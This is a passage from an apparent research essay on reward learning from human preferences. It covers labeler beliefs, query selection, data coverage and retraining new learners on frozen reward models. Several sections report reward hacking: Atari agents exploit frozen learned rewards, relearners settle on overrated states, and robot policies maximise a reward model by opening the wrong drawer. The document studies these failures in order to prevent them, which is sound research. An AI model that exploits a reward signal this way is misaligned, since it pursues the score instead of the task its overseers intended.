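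That exception is not very surprising, because in the risky-step example labelers favour the same action whenever they believe the error rate is below 50%. A small mismatch therefore doesn't change which answer is more likely, and it can even make the answers more consistent. When the agent errs 10% of the time, labelers who expect no errors choose the risky step 73% of the time, compared with 69% for labelers with the correct belief. Labelers' overconfidence in the agent would then give the learner a slightly clearer signal, though this may not be what happened in the gridworlds.

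The researchers also ran a study in which people judged an automated car's driving. They prompted one group to see the car as a safe driver and another to see it as an unsafe one, and gave a control group no such prompt. Of 259 people recruited, 146 passed the checks, and the analysis covered 138. The two prompted groups gave significantly different preferences (p = 0.015).

The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each group, the chance that the first scores higher is 31 percentage points greater than the chance that the second does. The two groups prompted in opposite directions differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group.

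The analysis also used only answers that people were very confident about. Participants reported their confidence after seeing the prompt, so the prompt may have influenced which answers were kept. If it made people more confident about some clips than others, it could produce a difference between the groups even if nobody's choices changed. I still think the basic claim is likely true, especially given the evidence from the virtual dogs, but this study doesn't establish how strongly beliefs affect ordinary labelling.

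### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm expects

Researchers can also choose a preference model first and then get people to follow it, whereas the belief-based model tries to describe how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this, mostly with the delivery van from the earlier tests of partial return and regret. The three methods were meant to change how people expressed their preferences without changing what people wanted.

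The first method showed people each segment's partial return or regret next to the video, but the researchers did not tell them to use the number. Computing that number requires the true reward, so the method is useful only for testing whether people can be influenced.

The second method was a course in which people learned to calculate one of the two quantities, worked through an example and practised on pairs of segments with feedback. They were also told what to ignore. For example, those learning partial return were told not to choose a path just because the van looked likely to score more later. In a follow-up, people took the same course and then judged a spaceship task with different rewards.

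The third method changed only the question. The researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage answers based on partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage answers based on regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how many answers matched a rule that always picks the segment with the higher partial return or the lower regret. In each cell, the first figure is for the control group and the second is for the group the researchers tried to influence.

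| Method | Answers matching partial return | Answers matching regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Course, same task | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Course, new task | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| New question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every control group, more answers matched regret than partial return. This agrees with the earlier finding that regret describes people better, and it left less room for the regret methods to increase the match. All four changes towards partial return were statistically significant. For regret, only the display and the course in the same task had a significant effect.

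People who had learned about regret found it harder to stay focused on the new task than those who had learned about partial return. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the difficulty at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.2 for the partial return group. They also felt less able to calculate the measure they had been taught. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching regret as an intuition instead of a calculation.

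After the course, the researchers asked people which path had the highest "score so far" or the highest "biggest possible final score", instead of which path they preferred. The results therefore combine the effects of the course and a very direct question. People can answer an arithmetic question like this only if they know the reward. They had learned it at the start, but the question couldn't be used for considerate driving, where people have no known reward to calculate with.

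The experiments with courses and questions were also small, with nine or ten people per group. The statistical tests treated each answer as independent, but one person's 50 answers are likely to resemble each other, so the p-values are probably too low. In the question experiment, the researchers removed 33 of the 60 participants for poor comprehension or attention.

Another experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could end badly. As before, asking about decision-making did not bring people's answers closer to regret. The share that matched it fell from 65.9% to 61.2%, though this could be chance. The researchers also tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, even when that depended on luck. By one measure, it moved people significantly towards regret instead. The effect of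 a new wording is evidently hard to predict, so it makes sense to test it first on a task with a known reward.

### Do these methods tie the answers to one algorithm?

In most comparisons, rewards learned from the influenced answers led to nearly optimal driving more often. The clearest exception was the partial-return course in the original task, where the learned rewards did poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attributed this partly to a lack of segments that ended early. Partial return needs such segments to determine the constant in the reward. Adding 50 simulated answers about them improved the results.

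A course ties people's answers to a preference model rather than a learning algorithm, so rewards fitted with the right preference model can still be used with Q-learning, PPO or any other algorithm. The risk is that someone later reuses the answers and assumes the wrong preference model. Even then, the result may be good in the original task. The partial-return model did well on answers from people who had been taught the regret model, possibly because it recovered the optimal advantage.

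The preference model still matters for transfer, because the optimal advantage can mislead a learner when the environment changes. Answers based on partial return describe what happened in the segment and don't depend on what anyone will do next. Teaching people to judge by partial return could therefore make their answers less specific to one learner, although I don't know of an experiment that tests this with several learners.

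However, people who had been taught the partial return rule said they agreed with it less often than people taught the regret rule agreed with theirs, averaging 4.2 versus 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Many in the partial return group had evidently given answers they didn't fully believe in. If the true reward is unknown, a designer can't check whether such answers still express what people want or only reflect how well they followed instructions.

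### Should labelers judge for a particular learner?

The risky step shows the conflict between suiting one learner and suiting others. In the table below, a learner does whatever most labelers preferred:

| What labelers expect | Step they prefer | Result if the learner errs 10% of the time | Result if the learner errs 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | Risky | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Errors 80% of the time | Safe | 0 | 0 |

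Answers meant for the weak learner protect it but leave the strong learner 0.8 worse off. The weak learner may also become strong by practicing the risky step, but it never gets that practice if the answers always steer it away. Answers that assume perfect play suit the strong learner but push the weak one into a step that usually goes wrong, which could be dangerous if the learner is driving a car.

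The stakes determine how much skill is enough. If success is worth g and failure costs l, the risky step is worth taking when

ε < g / (g + l)

With g = l = 1, the limit is 50%, but it falls to 10% if the loss from failure, l, rises to 9. A labeler who slightly overestimates learners' skill will then recommend the risky step to learners that should avoid it.

However, the conflict largely disappears for a learner that considers the whole run. Like the optimal advantage, the advantage under any fixed policy B amounts to the original reward with potential-based shaping:

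A^B(s, a) = E[r + γV^B(s′) − V^B(s)]

Suppose people's answers reveal these advantages exactly, for the first step and for the move that follows the risky one. With no discounting, they are:

| Action | Labelers expect no errors | Labelers expect errors 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Safe step | −1 | 0 |
| Risky step | 0 | −0.6 |
| Right move after the risky step | 0 | 1.6 |
| Wrong move after the risky step | −2 | −0.4 |

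(In the second column, labelers also expect the learner to choose the safe step, since that is the better choice for it.)

A learner that errs 80% of the time and trains on the first column can expect 0 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.6 from the risky step and −1 from the safe one, so it takes the safe step. A learner that errs 10% of the time and trains on the second column can expect −0.6 + 0.9 × 1.6 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.8 from the risky step and 0 from the safe one, so it takes the risky step. Both make the right choice even though the labelers had a different learner in mind. A learner that simply picks the step with the highest number each time would take the risky step in the first column and the safe one in the second, regardless of its skill.

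People's beliefs about the learner do the most harm when the learner treats each answer as an instruction for a single step. They also do harm when people never judge what happens after the risky step, or when their beliefs change while they are answering. Real answers will often have at least one of these problems, and fitted advantages contain other errors too. Still, it seems better to learn the value of success and failure and let each learner discover its own risks than to have labelers guess those risks in advance.

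This resembles the earlier distinction between a reward that describes the goal and one that guides a learner with particular limits. When labelers allow for a learner's weaknesses, their answers mix guidance for that learner with a description of the goal. That is fine if only that learner will use the answers, but they are a poor basis for a reward that will train other learners.

### What to tell labelers

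Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labelers what the agent can do. This advice suits answers that will train only one learner whose skill is fairly stable. For example, someone could tell labelers that the robot gets through the narrow gap about nine times in ten, and show them typical clips, including failures. Showing only its best attempts would give the wrong impression. If the learner improves a lot during training, labelers need new information, and their older answers may no longer apply.

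If the answers may train other learners, I would ask about outcomes instead. Segments should continue until the consequences of a risky decision are visible, so labelers don't have to guess them. Labelers could be told, "Judge what happens in the clip, not what you think the robot will do next." This instruction encourages people to judge by partial return, so the dataset also needs segments that end early. The answers also have to show how far apart the outcomes are, not only their order.

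If a weak learner could hurt someone by trying a risky step, a separate rule can forbid that step until tests show that the learner is good enough. Developers can later change the rule without collecting new answers. If labelers instead mark the step itself as bad, the restriction becomes part of the reward, where a later user may not notice it.

Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibrating people's beliefs about the learner from manipulating them. Telling labelers something false to get more convenient answers is a practical problem as well as an ethical one. If labelers are told that a robot is an expert and then watch it drop three cups, they will form their own opinion, and nobody will know whether their answers reflect what they were told or what they saw.

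### What to record with the answers

A later user can allow for beliefs only if somebody wrote them down. These details would take little space next to the answers themselves:

- the version of the policy that produced each segment, and when the labeler judged it
- what labelers had seen or heard about the learner beforehand
- how often labelers expected it to succeed at the difficult parts
- the exact question, any training, and any numbers on the screen
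- whether labelers knew that a system would learn from their answers
- the preference model that the designers had in mind

The item about learning systems is included because, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, earlier research found that people often change their answers when they think a system will learn from them. Some override their own judgement to teach the system the norms they want it to have.

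Asking labelers what they expect is easy, but they may not be able to express their expectations as numbers. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes estimating evaluators' beliefs with a model, so that an algorithm can learn the right values even when evaluators misunderstand what an AI system is doing. The paper makes a preliminary suggestion to use the internal representations of large AI models to imitate what people believe. An error in the estimated belief would become an error in the reward, so it would help to check the estimates on tasks where researchers already know both the reward and what people were told.

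## Choosing which behaviour to ask people about

Labelers can judge only the behaviour they see, which usually comes from a single policy, the *sampler*, that trains alongside the reward model. At first the sampler mostly fails, and later it mostly does the task in its own way. The reward model learns from this behaviour, but it also assigns rewards to behaviour the sampler never produced, and another learner may learn from those rewards.

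### The room the sampler never visits

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) uses a gridworld with two rooms joined by a small doorway. The agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The sampler usually stays there, so labelers see little of the outside room.

As an invented example, suppose the true reward is 1 per step inside the region the sampler visits and 0 outside it. The fitted reward model gives exactly 1 inside, but extrapolates to −0.5, 0.2 and 3 on three squares outside. No answer contradicts these numbers, and the sampler does well because it never visits those squares. A new learner that starts outside the region, or explores more, can find the square the model scores at 3 and stay on it. McKinney and colleagues found spuriously high rewards outside the region their sampler visited. Their labels came from a program that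 knew the true reward, so careless labelers were not the cause.

Adding a few segments from outside may not fix this. If labelers compare these segments only with each other, and all are the same length, the answers don't determine what constant to add to the outside rewards, so the model can overrate the whole outside room. Some questions have to compare segments from the two rooms, or include segments that pass through the doorway.

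Narrow data can also damage a reward model that used to work. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) took a reward model for closing a drawer and added 200 comparisons that favoured closing it from the right. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave high rewards only in a small region, so a robot might push the table from the right instead of closing the drawer. Freezing the original network and training a small correction to it largely prevented the damage. These labels were also synthetic, and about 10% were deliberately wrong.

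### Choosing among recorded segments

The simplest rule is to draw pairs at random from the recorded behaviour. Christiano and colleagues instead fitted several reward models (an ensemble), each to a different random resample of the same answers. They drew many candidate pairs, had each model predict the labeler's choice, and asked about the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

Here is the calculation for three pairs and an ensemble of three, with invented returns:

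| Pair | First segment's lead in return, by model | Predicted chance that the labeler picks it | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, −2 | 88%, 50%, 12% | 0.097 |
| B | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 52%, 50%, 48% | 0.0004 |
| C | 5, 3, 1 | 99%, 95%, 73% | 0.013 |

For pair A, the average prediction is 0.5, so the variance is (0.381² + 0² + 0.381²)/3 = 0.097. The program would ask about A first.

The models disagree about the lead by the same amount in A and C, but the variance for C is only about a seventh as large, because the choice formula flattens out near 100%. *S-EPOA* (2024) derives the more general result that, if the models' errors are equally large for all segments, this variance grows as the true returns of two segments get closer. The rule therefore tends to send people pairs of segments that are hard to tell apart.

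*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, includes two other rules. *Entropy* selection uses one reward model and picks the pairs for which its prediction is closest to 50%. With model 2 alone, A and B would tie, even though the segments in B are probably almost equally good and the program would learn little from an answer about B. *Coverage* selection spreads the questions out so that no candidate is far from the nearest chosen one. A program can also combine rules by shortlisting pairs with high disagreement and then spreading its choices across that list.

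*UBP2* (2026) describes a more optimistic rule, which adds the standard deviation of the predictions to their average. Pair C scores 0.89 + 0.12 = 1.01 and pair A scores 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81, so C comes first. The score also depends on the order of the segments. If C's two segments were swapped, it would score 0.11 + 0.12, or about 0.22.

Christiano and colleagues call disagreement a crude approximation, and would ideally choose questions by their expected *value of information*, which is how much better the agent will do, on average, once it has the answer. Suppose a robot can take a short route, worth 4 or 10 with equal probability, or a long route worth 6. Without asking, it takes the short route and expects 7. If a labeler reveals what the short route is worth, the robot gets 10 half the time and switches to the long route for 6 the other half. That averages 8, so the answer is worth 1.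 The same answer is worth nothing to a robot too wide for the long route, because it has to take the short route either way, so even under the ideal rule, the choice of questions depends on which learner will use the reward.

### Inventing behaviour to ask about

These rules can only choose from recorded segments. If the sampler never enters the outside room, the program has no segments from that room to show people, even if the ensemble's predictions about it differ widely.

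Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, get around this by inventing the behaviour. They first train a model of how the environment works, using data from random exploration. Then they search for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) measures how realistic the trajectory is, λ sets how much realism matters, and J is one of four scores:

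- disagreement within an ensemble of reward models
- high predicted reward, to find behaviour that the model overrates
- low predicted reward, to check its idea of what is dangerous
- distance from everything people have already labelled

Labelers mark each step of the result as good, unsafe or neutral, although the method could also use comparisons.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a map and avoid a trap in the upper right. During reward learning it started in the lower left, so ordinary runs almost never reached the trap. In the final test it started in the upper right. Agents whose rewards were learned from ordinary runs failed 75% of the time. When the rewards were learned from invented trajectories, the reward model classified every unsafe state correctly and the agent never entered the trap.

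Reddy and colleagues designed this map so that ordinary runs would miss the trap, and they used a program to simulate the user. Much of the benefit came from being able to ask about the whole map. The four scores only made learning faster than asking about random positions did, though they helped more in a car-racing game. Navigation worked only when the search could ignore realism, while the racing game worked best when every trajectory obeyed the learned physics.

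The model of the environment also has gaps. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the agent trained on only 5 to 9 and was tested on only 0 to 4, but the researchers trained their image generator on all ten digits. A generator trained on only 5 to 9 would presumably have been bad at producing a 2.

### Behaviour from several agents

Another way to widen the choice is to record more than one policy. *EnQuery* (2024) uses an ensemble of policies to produce varied questions about how a robot should move around people. Its baseline uses a single policy and randomises the robot's start and goal and the positions of people and obstacles, which varies the situations but not how the robot responds to them.

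A natural extension would be to train one agent on each reward model in an ensemble, then show labelers pairs in which two agents act differently from the same starting point. In the two-room example, the agent trained on the model that gives 3 to an outside square would go there, and a labeler would see the mistake. But if every model underrated the outside room, all the agents would stay inside. Adding agents with different algorithms, more exploration or different starting points would help. This method requires a training run per agent, so it makes most sense when labels are much more expensive than computing.

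Variety is easier to get with language models because many trained models already exist. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collects answers to each prompt from 30 models in 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and chooses two of the answers to compare.

### Does careful selection beat random questions?

Asking people about behaviour on which the learned reward models disagree often improves results, but not reliably. Christiano and colleagues found that it made results worse in some tasks, but *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses this method because it had reliably produced better policies than the alternatives in earlier comparisons.

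Part of the explanation may be how many answers the program already has when it starts choosing questions. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), a simulated running robot that started with 50 answers scored 41.6 when questions were chosen by disagreement and 34.2 when they were chosen at random. The advantage was smaller with 25 or 100 initial answers. The paper suggests that 25 answers are too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without selecting questions.

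The benefit of choosing questions by uncertainty also depends on how uncertainty is measured. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests several methods, each with questions chosen by uncertainty and with questions chosen at random. Ensembles did clearly better with the chosen questions. A method based on dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to see how much its predictions change, did not improve, and the paper's own method performed about the same either way.

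In *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed gave only a modest improvement. The amount of behaviour in each question mattered more than which segments the program picked. Longer segments are therefore an easy way to widen coverage, though they make it harder to tell which step a labeler liked.

Random questions did especially well in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The models were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. Selecting uncertain prompts, and then pairs of responses with a large predicted gap, gave no consistent improvement over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Selection did help when training was fragile. With one small model and one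 judge, accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.55 points with random pairs, because some runs collapsed, but stayed level with selected pairs. All the labels came from reward models and other language models, not from people.

### One model's questions, another model's data

A question chosen by disagreement provides information that one particular ensemble lacks. Another reward model, with a different network or different inputs, may already predict that answer correctly and need answers to other questions. Selecting by disagreement also leaves out questions on which the ensemble's members agree, such as pair C. If they agree because they share a helpful assumption, a model without that assumption never gets the examples it needs. And since the selected pairs overrepresent close calls, a new model trained on them may misjudge how often easy cases occur.

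A direct test would let one reward model choose the questions, fit several different models to the answers, and train several learners on each. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment like this. Melikidze and colleagues come closest. They use an ensemble to choose the pairs, then use the labelled data both to fit a separate reward model and to train a language model with DPO. The table shows improvements over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

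| How the pairs were chosen | Language model trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain prediction (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always the same small and large model (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

DeltaQwen needs no labels because it assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It produced the best data for DPO and the worst for a reward model, and its advantage shrank sharply with two alternatives to DPO. InfoMax was worse than random for DPO, and its small lead for reward models is within the margin the researchers attribute to chance. DeltaUCB did well for both DPO and reward models, so data chosen with one model's estimates can be useful for other purposes.

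These results show that the same comparisons can suit one training method but not another. They don't isolate the effect of changing models, because every test began from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and no model was trained on pairs it had chosen itself. The labels came from a language model rather than people.

Two smaller findings suggest that different reward models share some gaps. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a rank correlation of about 0.72 between prompt difficulty as measured by two reward models trained on different data. In *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), most of the benefit remained when one reward model selected instructions for rewriting and another labelled the answers.

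The most thorough evidence comes from supervised learning, where a model learns to give the right label to each example, so it applies to reward learning only by analogy. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) used one text classifier to choose which sentences people should label, then trained another classifier on them. Classifiers trained on their own choices beat random selection in 60.9% of cases, but those trained on another's choices did so in only 37.5%. For instance, one neural network classified 67.2% of movie-review sentences correctly after training on random examples, 67.0% after training on its own choices and 65.1% after training on those of a much simpler classifier. In a second task, finding names in text, the selected data consistently helped even when a different model had chosen it.

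Later language models did better. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) tested 72 combinations in which one pretrained model chose the data and another used it. The chosen data was better than random data in 40 combinations, worse in 17 and not clearly different in 15. Ignoring the first 500 labels, it was worse in only 5. A rule that combined uncertainty with variety was better than random in 20 of 24 combinations, while pure uncertainty was better in 10 and worse in 11. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that pure uncertainty picks clusters of similar examples that differ from model to model, while the combined rule samples along the whole boundary between the classes.

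Gaps in the training data probably harm a reward model more than they harm a text classifier. Mislabelling one sentence in a thousand lowers a classifier's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. But if a reward model overrates one state in a thousand, a learner that finds that state may build its whole policy around it.

### What coverage theory requires

Suppose a learner ends up with policy π̂ because the reward model gives it the highest return. Let J be the true return, Ĵ the return under the reward model, and π\* the target policy, the one we would like. Then

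J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The left side is what the learner loses. The first bracket is small if the reward model is accurate about the target policy. The second is small only if the model is also accurate about the policy the learner found. In a ten-step run in the two-room example, the target policy stays inside and the first bracket is 0. A learner on the square worth 3 has an estimated return of 30 and a true return of 0. The second bracket is therefore 30, while the actual loss is 10.

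Data that covers the target policy is enough if the learner is cautious. Suppose the learner maximises L, a lower bound on each policy's true return. Its return then falls short of the target policy's by at most J(π\*) − L(π\*), which depends only on the target policy. In the two-room example, a cautious learner would give the outside squares the lowest reward that the answers allow and stay inside. But someone who downloads only the reward model has no reliable way to compute L, and many learners maximise the rewards the model gives them.

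When nobody knows which learner will use the reward, the data has to cover every policy a learner might reach. That includes clumsy policies, because a new learner starts out clumsy and needs useful rewards on the way to good behaviour. McKinney and colleagues suspect that some of their failures with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, came from a lack of such data. The data also has to cover the best policies of other robots, which may be able to go where the first one couldn't.

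If the reward has a simple structure, the segments can cover every policy without including every possible run. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, they only have to vary the features enough to separate their weights. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for language models in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. If there are enough prompts and they cover all directions in the feature space, training recovers the true weights exactly. Without full coverage, exact recovery is impossible, and the proof only bounds how much worse the trained policy will be than the best one. The theory assumes that the true rewards for the training prompts are known, so it leaves out errors from fitting a reward to people's answers.

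### Reusing recorded behaviour and old preferences

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer labels. It first learns from unlabelled recordings where different actions tend to lead. It then uses comparisons to find a short list of numbers that specifies which task an already trained policy should do. When an ordinary reward was fitted to the comparisons instead, its values for a simulated walker bunched in the middle of the range and led to lower returns. The new method's guarantee still depends on how well the comparisons cover the task. Only a learner with the same learned representation can use the list, so it is harder to pass on than a reward model.

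*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies preferences from old tasks to new ones, even for robots with different bodies. The method represents each old comparison by how its two segments differ, finds similar pairs in the new task and copies the old answers across, giving less weight to copied answers when the new pair looks unfamiliar. All the labels for the new task are synthetic, but the researchers report results as good as or better than those of methods that collect human feedback on it. This should work for general preferences, such as avoiding unnecessary movement, but copying old answers can't capture a preference about something that appears only in the new task.

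### Dividing a fixed number of labels

Suppose a team can afford 1,000 comparisons and expects other learners to use the reward later. No experiment has established the best split, so these numbers are only a reasonable starting point:

1. Spend 200 on random pairs from a wide mix of behaviour, such as random policies, scripted mistakes and unusual starting positions. Include pairs that compare different sources. These answers also give the ensemble enough data for its disagreement to mean something.
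2. Spend 400 on the current learner, spread over its whole training run. Choose half at random and half by taking the pairs with the most disagreement and spreading the choices among them.
3. Spend 200 on behaviour that other learners might reach. Train a few agents with different algorithms or settings on the current reward models, and compare their behaviour with the first learner's. If a good simulator is available, add invented trajectories with high predicted rewards.
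4. Use 100 only for testing, half from the current learner and half from the other sources, all chosen at random.
5. Keep 100 for problems that appear when a new learner trains on the finished reward.

The test pairs show where more labels would help. If the reward model predicts 85% of the answers about the current learner but only 60% of the other answers, the team should move some of the labels from step 2 to step 3. With 50 test pairs in each half, a difference of five or ten points could easily be due to chance.

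If only the current learner will use the reward, most of the labels in step 3 can go to that learner's behaviour instead. The wide mix in step 1 is still worth keeping, because the learner may change its behaviour late in training. The team should also record which rule selected each pair, so that anyone who later fits a different reward model can pick out the pairs chosen at random.

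## Testing a learned reward by training a new learner on it

Researchers usually judge reward learning by the final performance of the policy trained alongside the reward model. This is weak evidence about the reward model itself, because at each stage it only had to correct the policy that existed at the time. Suppose early human feedback taught a robot to stand up, later feedback taught it to walk, and the last few hundred answers compared good strides with slightly better ones. The finished reward model may be excellent at comparing strides but give little useful guidance to a robot lying on the floor.

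Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is an extreme case. Its reward comes from a classifier trained to tell an expert's behaviour from the learner's, much like the one Wiliński and colleagues used. Fu and colleagues point out that once the learner copies the expert perfectly, the best classifier outputs 0.5 for everything. The original learner is then as good as it can be, but a new learner would get the same reward whatever it did.

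A direct test of a learned reward model is to stop updating it, train a new policy on it from scratch and see how well that policy does the task. McKinney and colleagues call the new policy a *relearner*.

### More practice for the sampler, worse relearners

They ran this test in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In each run, a program used the true reward to label 2,000 comparisons, spread evenly over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the sampler trained in total, from 1 million to 8 million steps, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on every finished reward model, for a total of 50 relearning runs.

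The samplers did better with a larger budget, but the relearners did worse. Anyone who chose the budget based on the sampler's performance would have picked the worst one for the relearners.

McKinney and colleagues looked for an explanation in the comparisons. In an example with the largest budget, the segments were concentrated in the high-reward region, while in an example with the smallest budget they covered the range from bad to good much better. They suspect that with a large budget the reward model overfits to good running and learns too little about the transition from bad to good. As a rough illustration, suppose the sampler needs 800,000 steps to learn to run. With a budget of 1 million steps, that takes 40 of the 50 rounds, so 1,600 comparisons show a sampler that is still learning to run. With 8 million steps, it takes 5 rounds, so only 200 do.

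The effect may depend on the task. In a 10 × 10 gridworld, extra sampler training did not make relearners worse. HalfCheetah's true reward is simple, essentially speed minus a penalty for effort, and no human answered any of the questions. The relearners used the same algorithm as the sampler, soft actor-critic, with the same settings, so the experiment shows that a reward model can fail when a fresh copy of the same learner trains on it, but it doesn't test transfer to a different algorithm.

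### Averaging several reward models

The two-room gridworld, where the agent should stay in the inside room, produced a different kind of failure. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and got returns near zero. With the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers did about equally well either way, so this difference could not be seen from their performance.

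Averaging helps because networks trained on different resamples of the answers tend to make different mistakes where they have no data. Suppose the inside room is worth 10 per step, and five networks assign values of 12, −3, 1, −5 and 0 to an outside square that nobody visited. A learner that trains on the first network alone should go to that square and stay there. The average is 1, so a learner that trains on the average should stay inside. Averaging would not help if all five networks gave the square about 12.

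The sampler in this gridworld learned by trial and error, but the researchers computed the relearner's policy directly from the finished reward. A policy computed this way finds any place where the reward is wrongly high, and it skips the early stage of training, when a learner acts badly. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an ensemble would have helped the HalfCheetah relearners. McKinney and colleagues also warn that remedies from small experiments may not work at a larger scale.

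### Atari agents that found loopholes

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran an earlier test on nine Atari video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while their reward model was still changing, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the plotted runs for these three games, the predicted reward climbs while the game score collapses.

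The researchers also compared the learned reward with the game's own score on the play of successful agents. For Montezuma's Revenge, a reward model fitted to a program's labels matched the score well on the sampler's behaviour, even though retraining failed in that game.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of the learned reward only when they froze the feedback. During ordinary training, labelers can mark a loophole as bad soon after the agent starts using it, but a later user who has only the finished reward model has no labelers to make that correction.

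They also note that reward learning worked both with their algorithm, a form of Q-learning, and with the quite different one that Christiano and colleagues had used. But in both cases, the reward model was learned alongside the algorithm it trained. This is evidence that the method suits several algorithms, but it doesn't show whether a reward model learned with one can train another.

### Changing the environment but not the algorithm

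Researchers who learn rewards from demonstrations have tested reuse more often, because one of the main advantages of learning a reward over copying the expert is that the reward can work in new conditions. Fu and colleagues ran such tests with a moved wall and with a robot that had two disabled legs. They call a learned reward *disentangled* if it has the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics (the rules for how actions lead to new states).

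They proved that a reward can meet this standard for all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. If the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment links its states closely enough, then a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour is disentangled. In random environments with 16 states, they learned rewards and then redrew all the transitions. A state-only reward still led to optimal behaviour, while a reward that could depend on the action led to behaviour barely better than random.

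Other methods aim for the same result without that restriction. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) compresses states and actions into a representation that keeps as little information about the dynamics as possible, and learns the reward from that. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations under several dynamics. On the bicycle track, someone who rides to position 5 with normal controls and again with swapped controls clearly cares about the position, not the action called "forward". The method first cycles through the available dynamics, then picks those where another demonstration should reduce the uncertainty most. It needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

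These tests usually change the environment or the robot's body but keep the same learning algorithm. Fu and colleagues used one policy optimiser for all their maze and robot experiments. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same transfer tasks with a different algorithm, but keeps the settings and update rules from its own reward-learning stage. A reward that still works after a maze wall is moved may be hard for another algorithm to learn from.

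### One frozen reward, two ways of training on it

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a change of algorithm. They trained robot policies on Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that uses eight video frames to estimate the probability that the robot has followed its instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but it could easily pull the upper drawer by mistake, which was already partly open.

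The policy was a network that turns random noise into movements. In one set of runs, PPO adjusted all 252 million parameters of the part that generates movements. In another, the researchers left the network unchanged and trained only a small selector that chose which of 24 fixed noise patterns to feed it. They trained the selector with PPO and with GRPO, a related algorithm that compares each attempt with others in a small group. The table pools the runs that used the same underlying network.

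| What the algorithm adjusted | Success, before → after | Wrong drawer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Movement network, with PPO | 23% → 31% | 17% → 20% |
| Choice of noise pattern, with PPO | 22% → 7% | 20% → 83% |
| Choice of noise pattern, with GRPO | 17% → 6% | 17% → 84% |

The same frozen reward made one learner better at the task and another much worse. The selector was able to learn the task, since it succeeded 64% of the time with PPO and 88% with GRPO when it trained on the simulator's own measure of completion. The choice between PPO and GRPO mattered far less than what they could adjust.

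Luo and colleagues explain the difference by how hard the learner optimises. If training maximises the reward r but pays a penalty β for moving away from the starting policy π₀, the ideal result makes each run τ more or less frequent according to its reward:

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.63 for successes, 0.70 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.34 for all runs together, which leaves about 0.13 for the remaining failures. Suppose, for simplicity, that every run scored exactly the average for its kind. With β = 1, successes would rise from 23% to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 17% to 23%, because both would replace low-scoring failures. With β = 0.02, the small difference between 0.70 and 0.63 would have a much larger effect, raising wrong-drawer failures to 96% and reducing successes to 4%.

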